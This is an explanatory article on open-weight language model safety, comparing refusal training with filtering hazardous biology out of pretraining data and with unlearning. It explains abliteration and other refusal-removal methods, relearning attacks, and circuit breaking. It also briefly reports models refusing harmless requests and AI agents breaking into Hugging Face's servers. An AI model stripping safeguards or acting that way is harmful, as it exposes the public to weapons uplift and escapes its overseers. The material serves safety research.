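# Removing hazardous knowledge instead of relying on refusals, so that open models can be freely customized

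## Refusals, knowledge and the proposal to separate them

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly computing which fragment of text should come next. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions, as Anthropic does with Claude. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and OpenAI have each released at least one.

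Language models are trained in stages. During pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights until it predicts text well across an enormous collection of web pages, books, papers and code. Most of the model's knowledge of subjects such as history and chemistry enters the weights at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a far smaller set of chosen examples. It turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, and it shapes the assistant's manner and apparent opinions. Refusal training is part of fine-tuning. The developer trains the model on requests it should decline, until it answers most of them with some version of "I can't help with that".

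Anyone who has a model's weights can continue fine-tuning it, and that freedom is much of the appeal. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that open weights give startups, educators and governments tools they couldn't otherwise access, and let outside researchers study the models directly. The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse and ban accounts, as Anthropic did after it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Nobody can do that for a model running on a stranger's computer, so preventing misuse depends almost entirely on the model's refusals.

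### A model that will not answer and a model that cannot

When a chat model gives no useful answer to a question about how to grow a dangerous virus, it may have the relevant information in its weights but be trained to decline. Or it may lack the information, in which case even the most compliant version of the model would give a vague or wrong answer. These two cases can look the same from the outside. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point on terrorist misuse of AI, distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give, from its disposition, which determines how much of that help the user receives.

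The difference shows as soon as someone edits the weights. In May 2026 the Financial Times published a test, which The Irish Times ran as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, of a free program named Heretic. Reporters used it to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware, and the altered model then responded to a question about the lethal dose of ricin that the original had refused. Nothing in Heretic's edit teaches a model toxicology. Whatever Llama 3.3 had to offer on ricin was in the weights already. (Whether the answer was right is another matter. A model with no refusals will also respond fluently on subjects where it is wrong.)

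### How refusals come off

Ten minutes is enough because refusal turns out to have a rather simple form inside these models. As a model processes text, each of its layers passes on a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of several thousand dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the direction in that space that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

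$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They repeated this at every layer and at several positions in the text after the instruction, then kept the one candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. Writing $\hat r$ for that direction scaled to length one, they could erase it from any activation $x$ by subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x$$

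The same subtraction works on the weights themselves. For every matrix $W$ whose output feeds into the activations, the edit is

$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

and after it no layer can write anything along $\hat r$ again. This kind of edit now goes by the name abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". It needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers, only a list of harmful questions. Arditi and colleagues put the cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under five dollars of computing.

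The researchers tested this on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models gave harmful answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests; a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction had little effect on general ability. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 percentage points. Only scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The Llama-2 models resisted the attack better when they ran with Meta's default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With the prompt, the attack succeeded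 on 22.6 percent of test prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 79.9 percent without it. This offers little protection for open models, because whoever runs the model can delete the prompt.

Later work has shown that refusal is more complicated than a single direction. According to the review in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model can still represent a prompt as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, but pushing a model along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless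 ones. The single-direction method still works well enough for thousands of people to use it.

Refusals may be harder to remove from very large models. *Guardrails Under Test* cautions that abliteration is uncertain on the largest models and can damage their performance, though it also notes a successful removal on Kimi K2, which has around a trillion parameters. The same article describes another method, low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights. It cites a case where this cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals to roughly one percent for under $200 on a single graphics card.

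### Who removes them, and what else they lose

Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used the program to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are his own, and the download count doesn't show how many people used the models. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) also reported growth on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, from about 600 abliterated models in 2024 to over 6,000 at the end of May. CBS News later found more than 8,000 there under the search term "abliterated". Running Heretic takes two lines of instructions, and Weidmann said he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

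Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the American research institute RAND, said that several open-weight models her team tested for weapons risks in 2026 had capabilities comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Few developers seem to check for this before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models. One family met all the criteria they proposed for testing such models, and most met none.

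Many of those downloaders have ordinary reasons for wanting fewer refusals. Weidmann's stated objection is to a few companies deciding "what is acceptable and is not acceptable", and plenty of people share it. Some want a model with different politics, or one that can write a convincing murderer for a novel. Others are tired of lectures. But the available tools don't separate refusals by subject. The harmful instructions that Arditi and colleagues used ranged from defaming a politician to far worse, and a single direction controlled refusal for all of them. So a person who abliterates a model to stop it refusing political satire also stops it refusing questions about nerve agents, probably without having considered that effect.

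Abliteration does not give the customizer a model with different politics. In preliminary experiments, Arditi and colleagues saw no change in their models' personality outside refusal, so the edited model keeps its slant. Changing the slant requires fine-tuning, which, as Arditi and colleagues note from earlier research, can weaken a model's guardrails even when every training example is harmless. A person may therefore lose the hazard safeguards by removing refusals on purpose, by training the model on something unrelated, or by downloading a ready-made "uncensored" copy produced in either way.

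Even before modification, open models often have weak safeguards against hazardous biology requests. *BioTIER* (2026) tested whether 52 models decline such requests. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 47.1 percent on the requests a model should refuse, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 5.6 percent. Some working scientists see the weaker safeguards as a benefit. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), the researcher who writes at bede.im asked six models a question about preparing clinical samples for sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Unmodified Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered, and a molecular biologist marked the answers at 85 percent, above the 75 percent he gave Claude Opus 5. The experiment was small, with one question and one marker, but someone in that position would understandably prefer open weights and resent any safeguard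 that interfered with routine lab work.

### The proposal

If people are going to modify these models anyway, developers could try to keep the most dangerous knowledge out of them instead of relying on refusals to protect it. There are two main ways to try this. Developers can filter the training data so that the model never learns the subject, or they can apply unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge the model already has. Both target only hazardous knowledge, meaning specialist information that would help someone make or use a mass-casualty weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Much of what disturbed the Financial Times falls outside that definition. For example, the altered models also wrote stories describing child sexual abuse, which takes no specialist knowledge, so filtering virology out of the training data would not prevent it.

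Within its narrow target, the proposal is an argument with five premises.

1. A developer can keep the knowledge out of the model.
2. Ordinary customization does not bring it back. Someone who abliterates the model, or fine-tunes it toward another set of values, ends up with a model that still lacks the knowledge.
3. Deliberate relearning, by someone who fine-tunes the model on the missing subject, is hard enough to matter.
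4. The model cannot get the knowledge another way, for example from documents that a user supplies.
5. What remains is worth using.

Each of the five premises has doubters, but if all of them hold, a developer can publish the weights and let people change the model's values freely, because changing its values would not give it the missing knowledge of virology.

Whether hazardous knowledge can be kept out of a model depends on how far it can be separated from general competence. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that a system that reasons like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives, because both require the same competence. It instead recommends building refusal so deeply into a model that removing it would wreck the capability, but concedes that no open-weight developer has publicly shown how. Explosives may be the hard case, because a good deal of chemistry applies to them, whereas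 the fine detail of working with a particular pathogen looks more like a body of facts that a model has either read or not. Experiments can settle how separable the knowledge is in each subject.

Researchers usually measure the effort relearning takes in fine-tuning steps, each a small update of the weights on a batch of examples. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that refusal training fails after a few steps, while TAR, a method that trains a model to resist being fine-tuned back toward dangerous behaviour, lasts for hundreds. The post calls the remaining barriers "frighteningly low" and adds that an attacker can give a capable AI agent the engineering work of breaking the safeguard, a problem that will grow with time. In University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Saad Hossain,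 who led a large comparison of tampering attacks on open models, said that present defences do not yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe. A step count also leaves out the difficulty of finding good training text on the missing subject, which may be the larger obstacle for a beginner but hardly an obstacle for a virologist.

The premise about supplied documents looks weaker now than when models only answered from memory. In the bede.im comparison, every model could search the web and open scientific papers, a setup that is now common. Removing knowledge from the weights matters less if the model can read and explain a paper that contains it. How much less depends on how much background the model needs to understand the paper and how much of the dangerous material is public.

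Critics say that unlearning and tamper-resistant designs either weaken useful capabilities or can be circumvented, according to Özcan and colleagues, who think it is far too early to dismiss the methods. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a different objection, telling the Financial Times that a model that never saw dangerous material might be "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using it for malicious purposes. I expect this to matter most where a hosted service relies on the model to detect bad intent, and least on a private machine where the owner has already removed the refusals.

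The premises matter differently to two kinds of people. The honest customizer wants other values or fewer refusals and has no interest in weapons. This person will never try to make the model relearn hazardous knowledge, but needs a model that stays good at everything else and does not regain that knowledge through ordinary edits. The attacker wants the missing knowledge, will fine-tune the model or paste papers into the prompt to get it, and does not care whether the model stays good at other tasks. An attacker can also download a model that a customizer has uploaded to Hugging Face. Today that copy comes with its refusals already removed. If the knowledge were gone too, the attacker would still have to restore it, which is the harder part of the work.

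Removing hazardous knowledge would hurt some honest users who need it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because, CBS News reported, closed models had misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. An investigator can remove a misplaced refusal from an open-weight model in minutes, but restoring a missing understanding of malware is much harder.

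### Uplift, and what a test score can show of it

All of this matters only to the extent that a model's knowledge helps someone do harm. The usual word for that help is uplift, which means how much more a person can do with a model than with the other resources available to them. A model that repeats the contents of a textbook to someone who already owns it therefore gives no uplift. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra describes bioweapons uplift as lowering the technical, operational or motivational barriers to acquiring such a weapon.

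*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public attempt to measure uplift in laboratory work, a randomized trial that ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory with a set of goals but no protocols. Together, the tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in for the virus. Of the participants, 76 were assigned to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

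Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. The model group did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent, but the difference just missed the conventional threshold for significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that a model raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the protocols at 21 of 22 recorded steps. Both groups nonetheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task.

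The trial therefore rules out a very large effect for novices using mid-2025 models, but not a modest one. With only nine completions in total, it could hardly show more. It doesn't directly measure the effect on trained biologists, and developers have since released much stronger models. The result matters for the proposal because removing knowledge can't remove more uplift than that knowledge provided. Guerra says of her own team's results that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long path through materials, production and release.

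Trials like this take months, so researchers who remove knowledge from models mostly rely on a written test. The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that WMDP is used to evaluate methods meant to remove such knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing yields a score of about 25 percent. Successful removal should move the score toward 25 percent without changing scores on other subjects.

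WMDP's multiple-choice format suits it to this job. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which traces the refusal direction through two small open models as they handle WMDP questions, presents evidence that making a model answer with a letter suppresses its tendency to refuse. The test therefore comes closer to measuring a model's ability to answer than its willingness, so abliteration alone should change the score little.

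The benchmark is only a proxy, though, as its name indicates. Picking the right option out of four is easier than producing a working protocol, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that models can score well because similar questions appeared in their training data, or because the wording reveals the answer. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, also found that many tasks in tests of this sort are no longer informative. Most participants in Hong and colleagues' trial never finished the work, even though the models they had already did very well on biology benchmarks.

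A low score is somewhat better evidence than a high one. If a model answered correctly before a removal and scores at chance afterwards, it has lost access to some knowledge, even if nobody can say how much this reduces real-world uplift. But the same model may score well again after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or with the right paper in its context, and only a second test under those conditions would show this.

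## A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained without biothreat text

The cleanest test of whether a developer can keep a subject out of a model is to train two models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with the subject removed, and then try to teach the subject back to the second. Training from scratch is expensive, so few people outside the large AI companies have tried this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did it for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They worked at EleutherAI (a research group that builds and releases open models), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and trained their models under a computing contract worth $476,000. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models share the same design and training settings and processed the same amount of text, so any large difference in what they know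 should come from filtering out the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the biology that WMDP covers, not actual weapons instructions. This biology is close to the dangerous material but harmless enough to discuss in public. WMDP's developers had collected 24,453 scientific papers on these topics, including the papers behind the test's questions, and another 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien's team used the first set as examples of what to remove and the second as examples of what to keep.

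### How the filter works

The training text contained about 410 million web documents, far too many to check each one with a large language model at a reasonable price. So the filter starts with a list of words, which is much cheaper to use.

To build the list, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B go through 15,231 of the papers marked for removal and pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The same model then checked whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. Some are predictable, such as "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola. Others are routine laboratory vocabulary, such as "bioinformatics" and the name of a standard liquid for growing cells.

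A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training set. This step only matches text, so it runs quickly on ordinary processors, and it clears 91.58 percent of the documents.

Documents with two or more terms went to a classifier, a small model called ModernBERT-Large that outputs a probability instead of text. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but dangerous information on the web might also appear in a lecture transcript or an exam, so they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added the rewrites to the training set. They removed a whole document if the classifier gave any passage in it more than about a 1 percent chance of belonging to the unwanted subject.

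The team built two main variants. The strong filter skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main pretraining phase, which covered 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 9.36 percent in the annealing phase, a final 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions. The weak filter applies the same rule in the main phase but uses the classifier during annealing, where it removed 4.96 percent. The researchers filled that gap with documents that had listed terms but that the classifier had cleared, so the model still trained on about as much science. In both variants, the team repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the full 550 billion tokens.

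All this added very little to the cost of training. For a model with $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the team measured the computation for one training run, in arithmetic operations, as

$$C \approx 8.32\,P\,D = 8.32 \times (6.86 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.14 \times 10^{22}$$

Building the classifier and running both stages of the filter over all the text took $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 0.83 percent of that. The weak filter took 0.61 percent.

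The filter takes little compute partly because it is crude. On a set of labelled documents, the word list caught 98 percent of those it should have, but only 44 to 58 percent of what it flagged was about the unwanted subject, depending on how many ordinary web pages the set contained. The classifier also made many mistakes because its threshold was low. Random samples of what the weak filter removed include a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about hiding source code. Nobody measured the error rate on the training data, because labelling enough of it would have taken a huge amount of work. Other researchers have since tried finer methods, such as filtering single tokens instead of whole documents.

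In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the work, the team says it was surprised that removing almost a tenth of the training text did so little damage. It took this as a sign that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. That seems right for a model's broad abilities, though someone who needs the removed material would disagree.

### Scores with and without the filter

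Before comparing the models, the researchers had to remove test questions that a model could answer without knowing any virology. WMDP's biology section has 1,273 four-option questions, and a program that always picks the longest option scores 46 percent. Three larger models that saw only the options scored between 50 and 55 percent. All three chose correctly on 405 of the questions, so the researchers dropped those and kept the other 868.

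They also built a version that hides the options. The model receives a question $q$, and the researchers compute how probable it finds each candidate answer $a$, adjusting for length so that short answers gain no advantage:

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

The model's choice is the answer with the highest score. The four options are never shown together, so the model can't eliminate the ones that look wrong. This version has 1,076 questions, and random guessing would again get 25 percent right.

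| Test (percent correct) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, guessable questions dropped | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
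| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

Both filtered models score at about chance when the answer options are hidden. They score 9 or 10 points above chance when the options are visible, compared with 18 points for the unfiltered model. The remaining advantage may come partly from knowledge the filter missed. Part of it is probably skill at multiple-choice tests, since it disappears when the options are hidden, but the hidden-option version is also harder for every model.

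To test whether the filter had removed practice with exam questions rather than biology, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both gained about two points on WMDP, and the gap between them did not change.

The weak filter barely lowered scores on the general tests, and the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The weak filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA is probably not real, because the paper gives the unfiltered model's score on that test as 47.1 percent in one comparison and 51.9 percent in another.

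These averages are a poor measure of performance on the subjects closest to the filter. O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions to test whether the model kept its knowledge of harmless biology. They left out the virology and medical genetics questions because those overlap with WMDP. That is a fair choice for their purpose, but those are the results a doctor or a vaccine researcher would want to see.

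A bigger reason for caution is that the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. The researchers trained it only until it passed 50 percent on the full WMDP biology test, then spent the rest of their budget on filtered versions. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, scores 72.4 percent on the full test and 46.3 percent with the options hidden. So the filter erased a margin of about 11 points above chance, and this experiment doesn't show whether it would erase a margin twice as large. Training on more text will also expose a model to more of whatever the filter misses.

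### The rival method, circuit breaking

The researchers judged how well filtering holds up against fine-tuning by comparing it with circuit breaking. They chose circuit breaking because earlier comparisons had rated it the most tamper-resistant of the methods developers apply after training.

Circuit breaking works on a model's activations. The developer takes a finished model and trains small add-ons to its weights at several layers, using two piles of text. On harmless text, the add-ons should leave the activations as they were. On text about the hazardous subject, they should turn the activations away from their old direction. If $h(x)$ is the original activation for a hazardous text $x$ and $h'(x)$ is the new one, training pushes toward

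$$h'(x) \cdot h(x) = 0$$

which means that the two arrows stand at right angles. Later layers then receive something unrelated to what they learned to use, and the model's output on the subject falls apart. The weights underneath still contain what the model learned in pretraining.

The researchers also tested a tougher version that adds latent adversarial training. This method disturbs the model's activations during training in whatever way best brings out the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to behave properly despite the disturbance. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and is hard to run reliably, and because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and often failed.

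Before any tampering, circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better when the model could see the answer options, and filtering did slightly better when it couldn't. Results also varied for attacks that only change the prompt. Circuit breaking did better when the prompt included 16 solved questions as examples, while filtering did better on average against prompts that a program had optimized to draw out correct answers. On this evidence, a company that runs its model on its own computers, where users can't change the weights, would have little reason to prefer one method to the other.

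### Teaching the subject back

The two methods gave different results under fine-tuning. The researchers trained each model on the papers used to write WMDP's questions, making two passes through them for a total of about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. This attack took roughly 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards, and they ran it four times per model.

The circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still clearly below the unfiltered model when the test ended. The paper plots these results without listing the final scores, so the exact size of the remaining gap is unclear. EleutherAI calls this property tamper resistance rather than robustness because the team never expected filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. It hoped the resistance would be enough against people who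 have little data.

O'Brien and colleagues describe this as more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods, which other researchers had consistently undone within several hundred steps. The comparison is broadly fair, but steps are an awkward unit because one step may process a single example or more than a hundred. This attack used 160,000 examples, while none of the earlier studies used more than 64,000, going by the batch sizes and step counts listed in the paper. The new test was therefore the longest by either measure, though by a smaller factor than the step counts suggest. The researchers stopped at 10,000 steps, so that number is neither a breaking point nor a guarantee, and they warn that a better-designed attack could well do more.

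The choice of training text matters at least as much. The version of *Deep Ignorance* published at the machine-learning conference ICLR (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) adds an experiment in which the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with documents that the filter had removed. They took the 80,000 that the classifier ranked most relevant and compared them with the WMDP papers, using 150 million tokens of each. Training on the removed documents restored noticeably less knowledge, especially on the version of the test with hidden options. An attacker who collects whatever looks relevant would therefore do worse than one who has an expert's reading list, though the researchers expect the difference to shrink for an attacker who has everything the filter removed.

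This is why they think a lack of good text will limit an attacker more than a lack of computing power. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand for little extra money, whereas WMDP's papers and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how much the quality of the text affects what a model relearns when the subject is truly dangerous.

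The most useful test for people who want to customize a model repeated the long fine-tuning run with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the WMDP papers. The filtered models' scores on WMDP didn't change. Circuit breaking failed quickly, even though the new training text wasn't about the subject it suppressed. A user who fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on company manuals could therefore accidentally restore its hazardous knowledge and upload the result without noticing.

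The experiment doesn't show that value customization is safe. WikiText is encyclopedia prose, and none of these models had been fine-tuned into an assistant, so they had no refusals to remove and no established manner to change. Still, the WikiText result is what one would expect if the knowledge is absent. Training on general text can uncover knowledge hidden in the weights, but it can't add virology facts that the text doesn't contain.

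### Two additions that the team tried

Circuit breaking suppresses a model's knowledge of biothreats, while filtering keeps text about them out of the training data, so a developer can use both. Models with both defenses were better than models with filtering alone at resisting prompts that included solved examples and attacks that directly altered their activations. They resisted long fine-tuning only slightly better, if at all.

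The other idea was to teach the model falsehoods, so that an attacker would have to correct its errors as well as fill the gaps in its knowledge. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the WMDP papers. One contained false details that a layperson would not notice, and the other was close to nonsense, full of irrelevant high-school cell biology. They mixed these versions into the data for the annealing phase. On the multiple-choice test, the models relearned the real material slightly more slowly, but in most other tests the false papers had no effect or made things worse, and they often raised the models' WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the field's vocabulary to guess better. They also think that thousands of separately invented errors did not teach the models a consistent false belief.

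### Facts and dispositions

Other groups had tried filtering for a different purpose. They removed toxic and generally harmful text, hoping to make models behave better, but found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. They suggested that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested one such pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models on 250 harmful requests. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complied and how competent it was. Without an attack, the filtered model scored 0.00 and the ordinary one 0.16, so the filter appeared to work. With examples of harmful answers in the prompt, the filtered model scored 0.85 and the ordinary one 0.67. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, both scored around 0.55.

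The researchers hypothesize that filtering can remove knowledge but not propensities. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them lacks it. Rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a request, needs no special information, and a handful of examples is enough to bring it out. Their test of this hypothesis used very small models. If it holds, it is mildly good news for the proposal to separate values from hazards, because a virology filter removes almost nothing that a person would want to adjust when changing a model's politics or manners. It would also mean that a developer can't use filtering to make those values permanent.

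### When the missing text is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well a filtered model uses information in its prompt. They had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers, then gave the models each question both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it (open-book).

The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but nearly matched the unfiltered model on the open-book test, so the filter gave little protection when a model was given the relevant text. EleutherAI notes that a small gap remained on the open-book test, perhaps because background knowledge helps a model understand what it reads.

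The test was deliberately easy. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the abstract at hand. A model could pass by finding the matching sentence, which is much easier than turning a technical paper into a working procedure or spotting a step that the paper leaves out. The result therefore shows that filtered models can find answers in an abstract they are given. The experiment didn't test how much they could do with a difficult paper, compared with a model trained on years of virology literature.

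Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models helped. They often failed to answer even with the abstract in the prompt, because circuit breaking disrupted their processing of the subject wherever the information came from. But an attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model first and then supply the paper. None of the defences the researchers tried stopped this combined attack.

A company that keeps its weights private could use the same property to control access. It could train a model without the subject, then connect it to a library of the missing papers only for approved biologists. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict access this way, because anyone can connect the model to any source.

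O'Brien and colleagues suggested in a footnote that a model with search tools adds little uplift, because if it can find a dangerous paper online, so can the person using it. That was reasonable in the summer of 2025, when most people used these systems by typing questions into a chat window.

### Could a model work out what it never read?

After the paper appeared, readers raised a deeper objection with O'Brien. A filter removes documents about a weapon, but it leaves the physics, chemistry and general biology that explain why the weapon works. A model that reasons well enough could reconstruct the rest from those, and if the user described only the effect they wanted, it might not recognize the result as a weapon. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the general science or weaken the model's reasoning, and either would ruin the model for everyone else. Some readers went further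 and argued that a model so easy to keep ignorant can't be very intelligent. *Guardrails Under Test* raises the same concern about the doctoral chemist and explosives.

One reply is that language models are poor at this kind of invention. The person who raised the objection conceded that this might be true but doubted it would stay true, and a safeguard that depends on models reasoning badly will not last long. Published weights also stay public, so later, more capable software can use them.

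A better reply is that much of the hazardous knowledge in biology can't be deduced. One WMDP sample question is about which mutations researchers observed in a particular kind of flu experiment. General biology isn't enough to work out the answer, because it depends on what happened in the laboratory. A model could propose candidates, but someone would have to test them, and a long procedure built on guesses can fail at any step. If so, filtering should work better for virology than for explosives.

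The experiment can't settle the disagreement over reconstruction, because the filtered models couldn't have reconstructed much. They are small models that score about 45 percent on MMLU, and the test scored ready-made answers without giving them any room to reason. Their chance-level scores with the options hidden are therefore weak evidence against reconstruction, even though they kept most of their general knowledge. A fair test would need a filtered model that is good at science and can reason before answering, and questions whose answers follow from the knowledge it retains.

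### O'Brien's second thoughts

By the autumn of 2026, O'Brien had become one of the paper's critics. He stood by the experiments but wrote that the paper was too optimistic about filtering. It was written to show off what filtering could do. He noted that it did report the weaknesses, but he now wished it had opened by saying that filtering keeps a model from learning a subject but is not enough once strangers have the weights, because they can fine-tune the model on the missing material or put it in the prompt.

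He was most critical of the argument about search tools. The footnote had assumed that a person who can find the information gains little from a model that finds it too. He said he had based this too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025 and failed to think ahead. His own work had since changed his mind, because although he knows how to program, he gets enormous help from a group of AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. An agent can save its user labour even when it knows nothing the user couldn't look up.

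That changes what a filter has to accomplish. Filtering out hazardous knowledge makes a model safe if the danger is mainly that a chatbot will tell a novice something obscure. But it would only delay an agent that can read the papers, plan the work and fix the mistakes.

O'Brien still expects aggressive filtering to work for a while, but to stop working as models become more capable. He wants open-weight developers to build a model that resists learning the hazardous subject at all and can't reason about it even with the relevant paper in its prompt. He thinks scaling up known techniques won't achieve this, because the necessary science doesn't exist yet.

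## Weapons-related knowledge unlearned after training

A developer can filter the training data only before training the model. If the finished model turns out to contain too much knowledge about viruses, the developer would have to clean the data and pay for a new training run. In unlearning, the developer instead trains the finished model for a few hundred more steps on text about the hazardous subject, mixed with ordinary text, to try to remove its knowledge of that subject and leave the rest unchanged. This doesn't require the original training data, so anyone who has a model's weights can attempt it.

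Researchers have proposed many unlearning methods and still compare new ones with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). Li, Pan and colleagues published RMU together with the WMDP questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). They mainly had closed models in mind. A company would apply RMU just before putting a model online, so that a user who got past the model's refusals would find no hazardous knowledge. This protection is much harder to achieve for a model that people can download and retrain.

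### How RMU works

Like circuit breaking, RMU works on a model's activations. The developer chooses one layer, usually an early one, and tries to make its activations useless to later layers when the model reads hazardous text, while leaving them unchanged for all other text.

Training works by reducing a number called a loss, and RMU's loss has two parts. For the first part, the researchers draw a random direction $u$, scale it to length one and keep it for the whole run. Let $h'(t)$ be the activation at the chosen layer when the model under training reads the token $t$. The forget loss is the squared distance from that activation to a point far out along the random direction, averaged over hazardous texts $x$ of $|x|$ tokens each:

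$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h'(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

The number $c$ sets how far out the point lies. The retain loss uses ordinary text and compares each activation with $h(t)$, the one that an untouched copy of the original model produces for the same token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h'(t) - h(t)\rVert^2\right]$$
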